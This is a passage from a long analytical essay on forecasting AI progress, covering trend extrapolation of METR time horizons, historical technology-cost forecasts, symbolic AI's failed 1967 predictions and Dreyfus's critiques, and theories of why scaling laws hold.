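This is the reference-class problem. Any event belongs to many classes, each with its own frequency, and the event doesn't determine which one to use. Alexander says the clock should start when the trend last changed shape. Epoch AI found such a change in 2024, so the figure for two years should arguably be 55%, not 22%. But that change was an acceleration. A trend can "end" in this sense because progress speeds up, so none of these figures is the probability of a stall. Someone who only wants to know whether AI will keep improving at all might reasonably count from 2012. Choosing between the dates requires some knowledge of what began on each, but Lindy's law is meant for people who don't have that knowledge.

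The assumption that we observe a trend at a random moment is doubtful too, because people start asking how long a trend will last once it has become impressive or once they suspect it is ending. Any real knowledge also overrides the rule. If a candle has burned for three hours and has a centimetre left, we would use the remaining centimetre to estimate how much longer it will burn.

Still, Alexander is right that anyone who claims progress is about to flatten bears the burden of proof. Even counting from September 2024, the chance of any change in the trend's shape within the next six months was only 23%. A critic who thinks the chance was much higher needs evidence about AI, which the general truth about exponentials doesn't provide.

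### An S-curve fitted in February 2026

Three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania did offer evidence about AI. METR had fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon, with an R² of 0.98. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and fitted an S-curve instead:

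h = γ / (1 + e^(−(δ₁d + δ₂)))

Here h is the horizon, d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. They chose the values that minimised the squared error in the horizon itself, not in its logarithm. The inflection, where growth starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. The mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

The comparison favours the S-curve because it has one more adjustable number than the exponential and because METR's line was fitted to minimise a different error, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. Squared error in minutes also gives nearly all the weight to the latest models. Missing a three-hour horizon by 10% adds 324 to the total (18 squared), while giving GPT-4 a horizon of zero instead of four minutes adds only 16. The years in which horizons doubled from seconds to minutes therefore barely affect the fit, though they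 provide much of the evidence for an exponential. Fitting logarithms gives those years far more weight, since a doubling from two seconds to four then counts as much as one from two hours to four. The data don't determine which error to minimise, so the choice is a practical example of Goodman's puzzle.

This kind of S-curve is symmetrical, so its ceiling is twice its height at the inflection. In June 2025 the frontier horizon was between o1's 40 minutes and GPT-5's three hours, which puts the ceiling at six hours or less. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in the same month as the paper, and METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours. *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), an essay from the US think tank FAI, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both released models on the day the paper appeared, that both models stayed on the exponential, and that this effectively debunked the paper.

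That conclusion was a little hasty based on the Opus result alone, because METR's interval started at 5 hours. Later results were clearer. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that the best 80% horizon reached three hours in April. A model's 50% horizon is usually several times its 80% horizon, so models had almost certainly passed the ceiling by then.

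But Ge and colleagues also had a second model, which the February releases couldn't test:

h = γ₁ × b × (1 + γ₂ × r)

Here b is the base model's ability and r is the contribution of reasoning, and each follows its own S-curve. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast from this fit stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off, so a language model released in February could fit both forecasts well.

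Progress doesn't appear to have plateaued since July. Claude Fable 5.2's index score in November was at the top of the range that Epoch AI had forecast by extending a straight line. But this evidence comes from a different measure, because METR's tasks have become too easy to place the newest models precisely.

Ge and colleagues also proved a theorem about why a sequence of S-curves can look like an exponential. It concerns the product of k S-curves whose inflections come one after another. Before any of them flattens, each grows exponentially, so the product grows as e^(kx). Each time one flattens, the growth rate drops by about one, and when the last flattens, the product stops growing.

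In this simple version the growth rate can only fall, but growth in METR's trend sped up. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025 but 131 days since 2023. The fitted model can accommodate an acceleration because reasoning enters only with o1, in September 2024. But another new technology could also enter partway through. Ge and colleagues say that people who know the field should judge whether to expect another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning. They also call continued exponential growth plausible and describe their aim as showing how fragile such forecasts are. They have a good case on that narrower point, because the exponential depends on new methods too.

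### The demand for a cause

In 2024, sceptics of scaling raised the more general objection that a trendline doesn't show when it will end. Processor clock speeds rose for decades, then levelled off in the 2000s when manufacturers decided that further increases weren't worthwhile. Aircraft are another example, which Alexander also uses. Each generation of engine improved until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it. This continued until the speed record reached about 3,500 km/h and nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor. Speed records alone could not have shown that this would happen, but Alexander thinks a good engineer and a good economist could have predicted it.

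The sceptics thought such causes were already affecting language models. Developers had used most of the readily available text, more would be expensive, and companies were releasing smaller models because customers wanted cheaper ones. These pressures were real, but progress continued, and within months developers had used reinforcement learning to build the first reasoning models. Sceptics had allowed that such methods might work for programming, but they expected domains like it to be exceptions. Their other main claim, that scaling alone would almost certainly not produce general intelligence, is still untested because so much of the later progress came from new methods.

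Forecasts based on known causes tend to make progress look harder than it turns out to be. The obstacles to a technology usually exist already, so a forecaster can list them, but the inventions that will overcome them don't exist yet.

Researchers can measure how far ahead a trend without a causal explanation can predict, though some critics hold that such a trend is no evidence at all. Long extrapolations can become absurd. Todd puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at around $65 billion in September 2026. If it tripled every year, it would exceed the present output of the entire world economy within seven years. A forecaster who knows the size of the economy can reject that extrapolation without knowing why the revenue grew. But its absurdity is no reason to reject a forecast for next quarter.

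### How well trends predicted 53 technologies

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested how well past trends predicted the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polystyrene, DNA sequencing and Japanese beer. For each past date, they averaged the previous five yearly changes in cost, assumed that this average would continue, and compared the forecast with what happened. This gave them 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead.

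In Farmer and Lafond's model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so a forecast should start from the latest value rather than from a line fitted to the whole history. The starting point also affects forecasts for AI. Epoch AI's straight line gave about 168 for the index in November 2026, but the actual score was 174. If the index rises 14 points a year, extending the line gives about 182 for November 2027, while starting from the actual score gives 188.

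They also derived how large the errors should be:

expected squared error = K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

K is the typical size of the yearly shocks, m is the number of past yearly changes the forecaster uses, and τ is how many years ahead the forecast reaches. The τ term inside the bracket comes from future shocks. The τ²/m term comes from misjudging the average rate of change, and it is the larger of the two in long-range forecasts.

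The cost of hard disks, for example, fell by about 44% a year, with K at 0.32. A forecaster with five years of data would predict a fall of about 330-fold over the next ten years. The formula gives a typical error of a factor of 12, so the real fall could easily be 28-fold or 4,000-fold. The forecaster can be confident that disks will become far cheaper but can predict the price only roughly.

The errors in the historical tests matched the theory well once Farmer and Lafond accounted for shocks that tend to carry over from one year to the next. In 2013, they could estimate that solar panels had only about a 5% chance of being as expensive in 2030 as they were in 2013, without using any knowledge of how a solar cell works. On average, the forecasts held up despite several sudden changes of trend in the records. This is the best evidence that a trend alone can justify a forecast, provided that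 the error bars reflect the real uncertainty.

Farmer and Lafond's evidence applies only partly to language models. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement over their whole record, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. A forecaster halfway through a record doesn't know whether the technology will end up among the 53 they kept or the 13 they dropped. They also measured costs in money and still called finding a constant unit a ubiquitous problem, which is worse for capability scores. Finally, they found that the faster a technology improves, the larger its shocks.

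The formula gives a finite error only when m, the number of past changes, is greater than three, and the trend since September 2024 has had only two complete yearly changes. Using quarterly changes would raise m above three, but the forecast would still rest on only two years of data at the new rate.

### What knowledge of inputs adds

If trends are fallible and theories of thinking are unproven, one compromise is to forecast from inputs. Wright's law, a simple version from engineering, relates a product's cost to how much of it manufacturers have made so far rather than to the date. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts based on production with forecasts based on the date. In the vast majority of cases, the two erred in the same direction and by a similar amount, so knowing a major input made little difference. One likely reason is that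 production usually grew steadily, so cumulative production also rose steadily over time.

Detailed knowledge isn't always an advantage either. Farmer and Lafond mention that experts' forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades.

Knowing the inputs behind a trend helps with forecasting when those inputs stop growing steadily. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses an estimate that better algorithms account for 46% of the growth in time horizons and computation for the rest. If the supply of chips stopped growing but algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the horizon would double about every 285 days instead of every 131. The plausible range for the algorithms' share is 31% to 71%, which gives doubling times of 423 to 185 days. This forecast can't be made from the trend alone, but it doesn't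 require a theory of cognition. The forecast probably understates the slowdown, because researchers also need computation to discover better algorithms.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique of METR's chart, reports that Jacob Steinhardt has compared the chart to the Keeling Curve, the record of rising carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Scientists can project the Keeling Curve under different policies because they can measure how much fuel people burn and calculate how much carbon dioxide it releases. AI forecasters can measure much of the input but can't calculate how much ability it will produce, so the middle position works when the inputs change but not when the same inputs start to produce more or less ability.

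### Forecasts against results

In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that almost everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months tended to take between six and eighteen.

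Todd's forecasts were higher than most people's but still too low. In August 2025, Todd estimated that the best model would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. But the best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd expected 23% by the end of 2026, but a model reached 53% a year before that.

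Most forecasters expected models to reach an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, but models reached it in April. Todd's forecast of six hours looked about right. Only his revenue forecast, $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year, may have been too high. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect yet on employment or GDP.

The record is more mixed over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The median was also close on a test of AI research tasks, but about 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. The blog Planned Obsolescence found that progress in language models surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023.

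Overconfidence was a separate problem. Carlini asked readers of a personal website for ranges they were 90% sure of. On one question, the ranges were so narrow that at most half of them could be right, whatever the outcome.

Many of the forecasts that were too low were made by extending a trend. Todd gives two reasons for the misses. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or revert to the older rate, and Todd often forecast something halfway between the two. Todd also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. The mistakes were therefore about which past period to extend and what scale to use, and past scores couldn't settle either question.

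The misses also aren't independent. Scores in mathematics and programming, time horizons and revenue all rose during the same acceleration, and anyone who failed to foresee it would have been wrong about most of them at once. Todd's list is therefore more like one large surprise than a dozen. We also can't tell from the results whose reasons were right, just as we couldn't use a year of correct tide tables to decide between the clerk and the astronomer. Early success has misled AI forecasters before, a mistake that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called the first-step fallacy.

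Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics, partly because of a view about thinking. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 published AI researchers was that AI would first solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, in about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of this by the end of 2027 at 7%, partly from a suspicion that solving hard problems with known answers might be quite different from having a new insight. That suspicion was reasonable, but a forecaster who ignored it would have done better.

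### Patel and Erdil on the same evidence

The results in mathematics also led Dwarkesh Patel to expect faster progress. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

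Patel bases these dates on an argument about what kind of work AI learns quickly, not on extending a curve. AI improved very fast at mathematics once it could work on well-defined problems with checkable answers. Patel thinks much of AI research is similar, because a researcher can try a new training method and measure whether the loss falls. If AI takes over that work, several years of progress could fit into one. AI has already begun to take over some of it. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development work as of August, up from under 1% in February.

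One critic, Cindy Wu, replied that the hard part is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't game. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers that there are many good measures, such as how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen. Patel adds that improvements spread from one measure to others because intelligence is general. For example, researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, for translation, but it turned out to work for much else. Patel therefore relies on a claim about intelligence, supported by a few cases, to get from better AI research to improvement in everything else.

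Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who helped refit the Chinchilla formula, is much less convinced. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a discussion published two weeks later, Erdil gave a roughly 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

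Erdil doesn't dispute that AI is improving quickly. The disagreement is about whether a feedback loop, in which AI keeps finding better ways to use a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data, would run for a long time or soon stall. *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* describes economic reasons to expect it to stall. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, for example, find that each further unit of AI progress has cost more in research spending than the last. That rising cost is also a trend, but it suggests that progress will slow, while the trend in capability scores suggests that it will continue. Which trend prevails depends on how much research a better AI can do per chip, and there is little past record of that to extrapolate from.

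Some of their predictions will be testable soon. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil expects that by the same year AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control a robot well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. If Erdil's predictions for 2027 come true and superintelligence has not arrived, that will be evidence against Kokotajlo's date but little evidence about whether Erdil is right about 2040.

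## Symbolic AI: an earlier forecast built on early success and a theory of mind

It is too early to check Kokotajlo's and Erdil's predictions for 2027, but an older set of predictions had a deadline of 1967. They were made by two founders of artificial intelligence, Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, and Allen Newell, a computer scientist. Simon and Newell had both kinds of reason for optimism, because their programs already solved problems and they had a theory of how people solve them.

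### Programs that used rules of thumb

Their approach became known as symbolic AI. A symbolic program stores information as strings of symbols, such as formulas in logic, and changes them by rules a programmer has written. Simon, Newell and their colleague Cliff Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist, which looked for proofs in elementary logic. Trying every sequence of steps would have taken far too long, so the program relied on heuristics, rules of thumb that often help but sometimes fail. Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, credits it with proving 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics.

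Their next program, the General Problem Solver, compared the present situation with the goal, found a difference, and looked for an operation to reduce it. If something blocked the operation, removing the obstacle became a new goal. Newell and Simon's everyday example was a parent who wants to take a child to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car can reduce. The car needs a new battery, so the parent's new goal is to get one from a repair shop, which can be reached by telephone. The program could use this method to get three missionaries and three cannibals across a river without the missionaries being outnumbered on either bank.

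Newell and Simon took many of their heuristics from people who talked aloud while solving logic problems. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, Simon regarded a program that simulated human thought as a psychological theory, just as the equations of physics are a theory. But the General Problem Solver only partly matched how people reasoned. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) points to a person who went back to correct an earlier step, which the program could not do. The logician Hao Wang also wrote a program that proved all 52 theorems in under five minutes without heuristics, so proving them with heuristics was weak evidence that heuristics are the core of intelligence.

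### Four predictions for 1967

*Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) publishes an address that Simon gave to operations researchers in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, which included four predictions for the next ten years. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long extracts. In them, Simon bases the predictions on recent programs and "the speed with which research in this field is progressing". He also says that "we now have the elements of a theory" of heuristic problem solving, but warns that there were still very few successful programs.

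| Prediction for 1967 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion | IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, about 30 years late |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | Software solved the Robbins problem in 1996, 29 years late |
| A computer will write music that critics find aesthetically valuable | No agreed date |
| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs or statements about programs | Partly fulfilled by 1972, in Dreyfus's judgement, but not for most theories |

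The two dated outcomes come from Sullivan's *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* (1997), and both fulfil the predictions only on a generous reading. Deep Blue's match wasn't for an official title. A person had posed the Robbins problem, which had puzzled mathematicians for 60 years, so the software proved the theorem but didn't discover it. Anyone who thinks that theorem wasn't important enough can instead count the Millennium Prize problem that AI solved in September 2026, which makes the prediction 59 years late.

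In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that "only moderate extrapolation is required" from existing programs to reach the problem-solving power they needed. Two years later a ten-year-old beginner beat their chess program in 35 moves. Newell and Simon had estimated that a human player considers far fewer than 100 positions before a move, and they wanted programs to be similarly selective. Deep Blue, the computer that finally beat the world champion, examined around 200 million positions a second, a method their theory gave little reason to expect.

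Extrapolation worked better in chess once there were past results to extrapolate from. In 1990 the inventor Ray Kurzweil used the steady improvement of chess programs to predict that a computer would beat the best human players by 2000, and one did in 1997. The comparison is hardly fair to Simon, because Kurzweil had three more decades of results and was forecasting an event only seven years away. Still, it suggests that a long record of performance was more useful for dating this event than a theory of how chess players think.

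### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Newell and Simon remained optimistic after the 1967 deadline passed. They used their 1975 Turing Award lecture, published in 1976, to state their theory in its most general form. *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (Newell and Simon, 1975) defines a physical symbol system as a machine that contains expressions made of symbols, and processes that create, change, copy and destroy those expressions. The symbols are physical patterns. An expression designates an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object, or to make its own behaviour depend on the object. Some expressions designate processes, which the system can carry out.

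Their hypothesis is that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Necessary" here means that anything with general intelligence, including a person, will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system, and "sufficient" means that any large enough physical symbol system could, with further organisation, show general intelligence.

They called this an empirical claim that might be false, and gave three kinds of evidence for it. Programmers had built symbolic systems for a growing range of tasks, and psychologists had modelled human problem solving with some success. They also cited the absence of specific competing hypotheses. That last argument was weak, because the lack of a better explanation doesn't make the existing one right. Frank Rosenblatt had also begun working on a rival approach, networks of artificial neurons, in the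 late 1950s, though it had not yet succeeded.

Language models put the "necessary" half in doubt. Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, argues that neural networks don't count as physical symbol systems, because they store what they learn in the strengths of their connections rather than in symbolic expressions. A defender of the hypothesis could answer that analysis may yet find symbols inside the networks, or that a reasoning model manipulates symbols whenever it works through a problem in writing. The "sufficient" half is very hard to refute, because any failure might only mean the system was too small or badly organised.

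Neither half of the hypothesis contains a date or an amount. Someone certain of it in 1957 would still not have known how many rules a champion chess program needs or how long it takes to write them. Unlike the astronomer's theory of the tides, Newell and Simon's theory didn't relate measurable quantities to one another.

### The first-step fallacy

In 1954, Anthony Oettinger produced a mechanical dictionary that translated text piece by piece, and many researchers thought good machine translation was close. US government agencies spent about $20 million on it over the next ten years. In 1966, a report for the National Academy of Sciences found that there was no useful machine translation and no predictable prospect of any. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had watched this earlier boom, thought it failed because researchers had quickly solved many problems, but only the easy ones.

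Bar-Hillel generalised this into what is now called the first-step fallacy. Researchers who get a computer to do something for the first time tend to assume that only technical work remains. But Bar-Hillel thought that getting from nothing to a poor performance was a much smaller step than getting from there to a good one.

Dreyfus thought this was too kind, because it grants that the researchers are heading in the right direction. Two other researchers had defined progress as displacement toward the ultimate goal. Dreyfus replied that the first person to climb a tree made progress toward the moon by that definition.

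Bar-Hillel's objection is about how far there is left to go, and a long record of measurements partly answers it, because a forecaster can see whether each gain takes more effort than the last. Dreyfus's objection is about direction, which is harder to settle with measurements. Someone climbing a tree to reach the moon gains altitude steadily until the top. We know the climb won't get there because we know some physics, and a critic who thinks a kind of AI is on the wrong path similarly needs a theory of what intelligence requires. So sceptics can't use the direction version of the fallacy as a neutral point of logic against people with theories.

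Some of the early methods led to later success and others did not. In chess, more search on faster computers eventually beat the world champion, so the early programs were a first step. In translation, mechanical dictionaries led to little progress, and good results came from systems that learn from large amounts of text. Early success was some evidence for a method in both cases, since a hopeless method will often fail at once, but nobody in 1957 could tell from it which method would keep improving.

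### Four assumptions behind the optimism

Disappointment didn't seem to discourage researchers. In 1967 Newell and a colleague retired the General Problem Solver, which filled the computer's memory on all but modest problems. They said that conceptual difficulties would remain even with more memory, but that their research on general problem solvers would continue. Dreyfus asked why researchers stayed so confident, and concluded that they were relying on an unexamined theory, which he divided into four assumptions.

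The biological assumption is that the brain, probably at the level of its neurons, processes information in discrete steps, like on/off switches. The psychological assumption is that the mind works on pieces of information according to formal rules. The epistemological assumption is that logical relations can express everything a person can understand. The ontological assumption is that the world consists of separate facts, each of which means the same thing in every situation.

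Dreyfus's example of betting on horses shows what is wrong with the last of these. A gambler normally looks at the horse's age, past performance and jockey. But the jockey may have just quarrelled with the owner, or the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, and either fact could decide the race. A person notices such things when they matter, but a symbolic program would need a list of everything that might matter and would have to check each item.

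The charge that nobody had examined the theory is less fair to Newell and Simon in 1975, since they set it out in full and invited evidence against it. But they attributed the slow progress mainly to modest resources, an excuse that can protect a hypothesis from almost any result.

A defender of language models can drop most of this, because the case for them doesn't depend on how neurons work or on whether people think by following rules. The defender still needs a weaker form of the epistemological assumption. A language model is a very long calculation, so its defender must believe that some calculation can reproduce intelligent behaviour, even if nobody can write it down as rules or understand it afterwards. People who expect training on text alone to be enough must also accept something similar to the ontological assumption, that a sequence of tokens preserves whatever matters about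 the world. They don't have to believe that each token has a fixed meaning, since how the network processes a token depends on the tokens before it.

Someone who only extends a curve for another year needs no view on these questions, but the curve will bend if the weaker epistemological assumption is false within the range of the forecast.

### How far the comparison holds

Simon's predictions don't show that a theory of cognition or early success can't support a forecast. His theory was wrong or at best incomplete, and it had no quantities in it, so we can learn little from its failure about a theory that made numerical predictions. The early successes were a handful of demonstrations on problems that suited the programs. They weren't a trend like those in METR's or Epoch AI's charts, and Simon had no way to calculate an error bar.

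Language models also respond to scale very differently from symbolic programs. A symbolic program that searches for a solution faces a combinatorial explosion. If a chess player has 30 legal moves at each turn, looking one move further ahead multiplies the number of positions by 30, so a computer that is ten times faster can't look a full move further. Clever pruning reduces the number of positions to search, but someone has to invent it. With language models, more computation has kept lowering the loss along a fairly smooth curve, so developers can plan around the gains even though they are small relative to their cost.

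Adding knowledge caused a similar problem. In 1984 Douglas Lenat began a project called Cyc to write down common sense as millions of facts and rules. One of his examples of what a program must understand was "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it." A reader knows that Mary wanted the dog, and would know that "it" meant the window if the second sentence were "She smashed it." Dreyfus objected that the more facts a program stores, the longer it takes to find the relevant one, whereas people find relevant facts more easily as they learn more. Training a language model of a given size on ten times as much text doesn't make it slower to produce its next token. It also handles sentences like Lenat's without hand-written rules about dogs or windows.

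Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus describe symbolic AI and neural networks as rival schools, the first using logic and modeling intelligence as problem solving, the second using statistics and modeling it as learning. Learning removes the most obvious bottleneck in symbolic AI, the need to write new rules by hand for every new subject.

Forecasts for language models still partly resemble the earlier forecast for symbolic AI. Inferring from the loss curve that a particular ability will arrive still goes beyond the measurements. Human design has also returned with reinforcement learning, because somebody must decide what to reward. Dreyfus raised this problem in 1992, arguing that the rules of a game settle what counts as success, but that in most human affairs there is no simple objective answer. The especially fast progress in programming and mathematics fits his argument.

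### Dreyfus's own forecasts

Dreyfus was right about symbolic AI. In 1992 Lenat gave Cyc a 60% chance of success, while Dreyfus expected the whole approach to be finished by the end of the century, and it nearly was. Dreyfus also had a theory, taken from philosophers such as Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, that people know what is relevant because they have bodies, needs and long practice in dealing with the world, not because they consult a store of facts.

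The same theory also led Dreyfus to predictions that proved badly wrong. In 1965 he sorted intelligent activities by whether a digital computer could ever do them. He classed translation between natural languages as totally intractable, and chess and go as activities that computers could manage only to a small extent. Computers now do all three very well. He had also observed that no program could play even amateur chess, and a program called MacHack then beat him.

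Dreyfus was more wrong about neural networks. By 1992 they offered the alternative to rules and symbols that he had wanted for years, but he thought they were merely getting their "deserved chance to fail". He argued that a network would not generalise as people do unless it shared enough of our concerns and our structure. He told the story, probably apocryphal, of an army network that was trained to spot tanks but learned to distinguish sunny photographs from cloudy ones. Networks do still sometimes learn the wrong thing. But language models have learned to generalise in recognisably human ways across a wide range of subjects without a body or a childhood, perhaps because so much of what people care about is in the text. Dreyfus did call reinforcement learning a small step in the right direction, which now looks like good judgement.

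In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, the MIT mathematician Seymour Papert (1968) had accused Dreyfus of treating his inability to imagine how an algorithm could work as a reason to believe that no algorithm would. This error is the first-step fallacy in reverse, because it takes early failure as a measure of what is possible. *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell*, a reply in the journal that had published their predictions, had offered forecasters a rule that would have helped Dreyfus: "Never make negative predictions." Following it protects a forecaster's reputation, since one success is enough to refute a claim of impossibility, while a prediction that something will happen can always come true late.

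### The fallacy applied to language models

Dreyfus's argument is popular again. In *The First-Step Fallacy*, a lesson from an online course, Bergstrom and West apply it to language models. They define the fallacy as the belief that recent surprising progress makes even greater progress inevitable. Their leading example is Amodei's forecast that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things. They also list shortcomings they expect to persist. One example is a search from January 2025, so the list can now be compared with nearly two years of results.

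Bergstrom and West mocked people who said that language models couldn't yet do maths or write good scientific papers but would improve. Those people were right about maths, given the models' results on open problems.

They also predicted that developers would run out of human writing and that models trained on the output of earlier models would get worse. This degradation, called model collapse, does happen when each generation learns only from the one before. Developers can avoid it by continuing to include human text and discarding bad synthetic text, which is easiest for code and mathematics. The recent losses of OpenAI's models show no sign of collapse, though a loss measured on code doesn't rule out a shortage of good prose.

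Other items on the list still hold, but less strongly. Bergstrom and West expected a narrow model to beat a general one on most specific tasks. A narrow model may still be cheaper, but general-purpose models now lead in mathematics and programming. Models still produce false claims and repeat errors from bad web pages, though less often. In the January 2025 search, Google's AI summary converted $50 an hour into an average of $67,254 a year, but full-time work at that rate pays about $104,000.

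Their best remaining objection concerns rare situations. They quote the writer Ted Chiang's example of a self-driving car that crashes into an overturned truck because its training contained nothing similar, though a person in a first driving lesson would know to stop. Solving an open mathematical problem also requires coping with something new, but the rules of mathematics stay fixed while the solver works, whereas the rules that apply in the world may change. Progress on rare situations is hard to measure because once developers know about one, they can train a system for it.

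Bergstrom and West were right that past progress doesn't make future progress inevitable. But they also asserted that these designs have "fundamental limits" and that serious problems would arrive soon. Their evidence was mostly a list of things that models did badly at the time.

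## Mathematical explanations of scaling laws

Bergstrom and West's claim that language models have fundamental limits would be easier to judge if we knew why the loss falls as models grow, because we might then be able to predict where it will stop falling. Since 2020, physicists and computer scientists have proposed several explanations. Most start from the fact that a few things in text are very common and a great many are rare.

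### Skills in order of usefulness

To predict what follows "2534 + 7261 =", a model has to add, and to continue a conversation between two physicists it needs some physics. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that prediction breaks down into separate pieces of knowledge and skill like these, which they call quanta. A model either has a given skill or lacks it, and it learns the skills in order of how often they help. Those frequencies follow a power law, so the skill in k-th place helps with this fraction of tokens:

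p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

Here α sets how quickly the skills become rare, and ζ(α+1) is the number that makes the fractions add up to 1.

Now suppose that each token depends on only one skill, and that the loss on it is b until the model learns that skill and a afterwards. A model with n skills still has the higher loss on every token that depends on skill n + 1 or a later one. Adding up those fractions, with an integral in place of the sum, gives the average loss:

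L ≈ a + (b − a) / (α ζ(α+1)) × n^(−α)

If α = 1, for example, the frequencies are proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, so the most common skill helps with 61% of tokens, the second with 15% and the third with 7%. A model with the 10 most common skills lacks the skill it needs on 5.8% of tokens. This falls to 3.0% with 20 skills and 1.5% with 40. Doubling the number of skills roughly halves the loss that remains above a.

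If every skill takes up the same number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), doubling the number of parameters, N, doubles the number of skills the model can learn, and the excess loss falls as N^(−α). Adding text helps less if a model must see a skill used a certain number of times to learn it. With α = 1, the 20th most common skill appears a quarter as often as the 10th, so learning it takes four times as much text. In general, the exponent for data is α/(α + 1), which is 1/2 when α = 1.

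Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task to check the mechanism. Each input was a string of bits. The first 500 bits identified one of 500 subtasks, and the network had to work out whether the three bits assigned to that subtask, among the other 100, had an odd or even sum. The subtasks' frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4. On any one subtask, the networks made almost no progress below a certain size or amount of data, and solved it above that point. But the average loss over all 500 subtasks fell as a smooth power law. A smooth curve can therefore result entirely from sudden jumps on individual subtasks, and someone who saw only the curve couldn't tell when a particular jump would come.

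Real language fits the theory less neatly. Across six models in the Pythia family, the loss fell with an exponent of 0.083. Michaud and colleagues left out a seventh, larger model that didn't fit the curve. If 0.083 is α, halving the loss takes about 4,200 times as many skills. Michaud and colleagues also tried to find the skills by grouping 10,000 tokens according to how training on each would change the smallest model's parameters. In one group, the tokens continued a sequence of numbers. The sizes of the groups fell with an exponent of about 1.24, against 1.08 in theory, but the uncertainty was at least 0.2, so this was a weak test. The loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes rather than in one jump. They suggest that such tokens depend on several skills, but they say their riskiest assumption is probably that models learn everything in discrete units.

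Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, looked for jumps in how models learn individual tokens, using over 110 training runs and models of up to 6 billion parameters. Most of the improvement on a token came in one fairly short stretch of training, at about the same point in separate runs, so chance is an unlikely cause. Many tokens improved early and fewer did so later, roughly following a power law. This distribution of times was enough to reconstruct the slope of the overall loss curve. When the researchers gave more weight to documents whose tokens were due to improve next, the loss fell 11% faster.

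This is good evidence that the timing of many small steps produces the curve's shape. It is weaker evidence that each step is a single skill, because Wang and colleagues fitted one S-shaped step to every token, which can hide more gradual learning. They also had to train models to find out when each token improved, so they explained the curve after the fact rather than predicting it.

### The dimensions of the data

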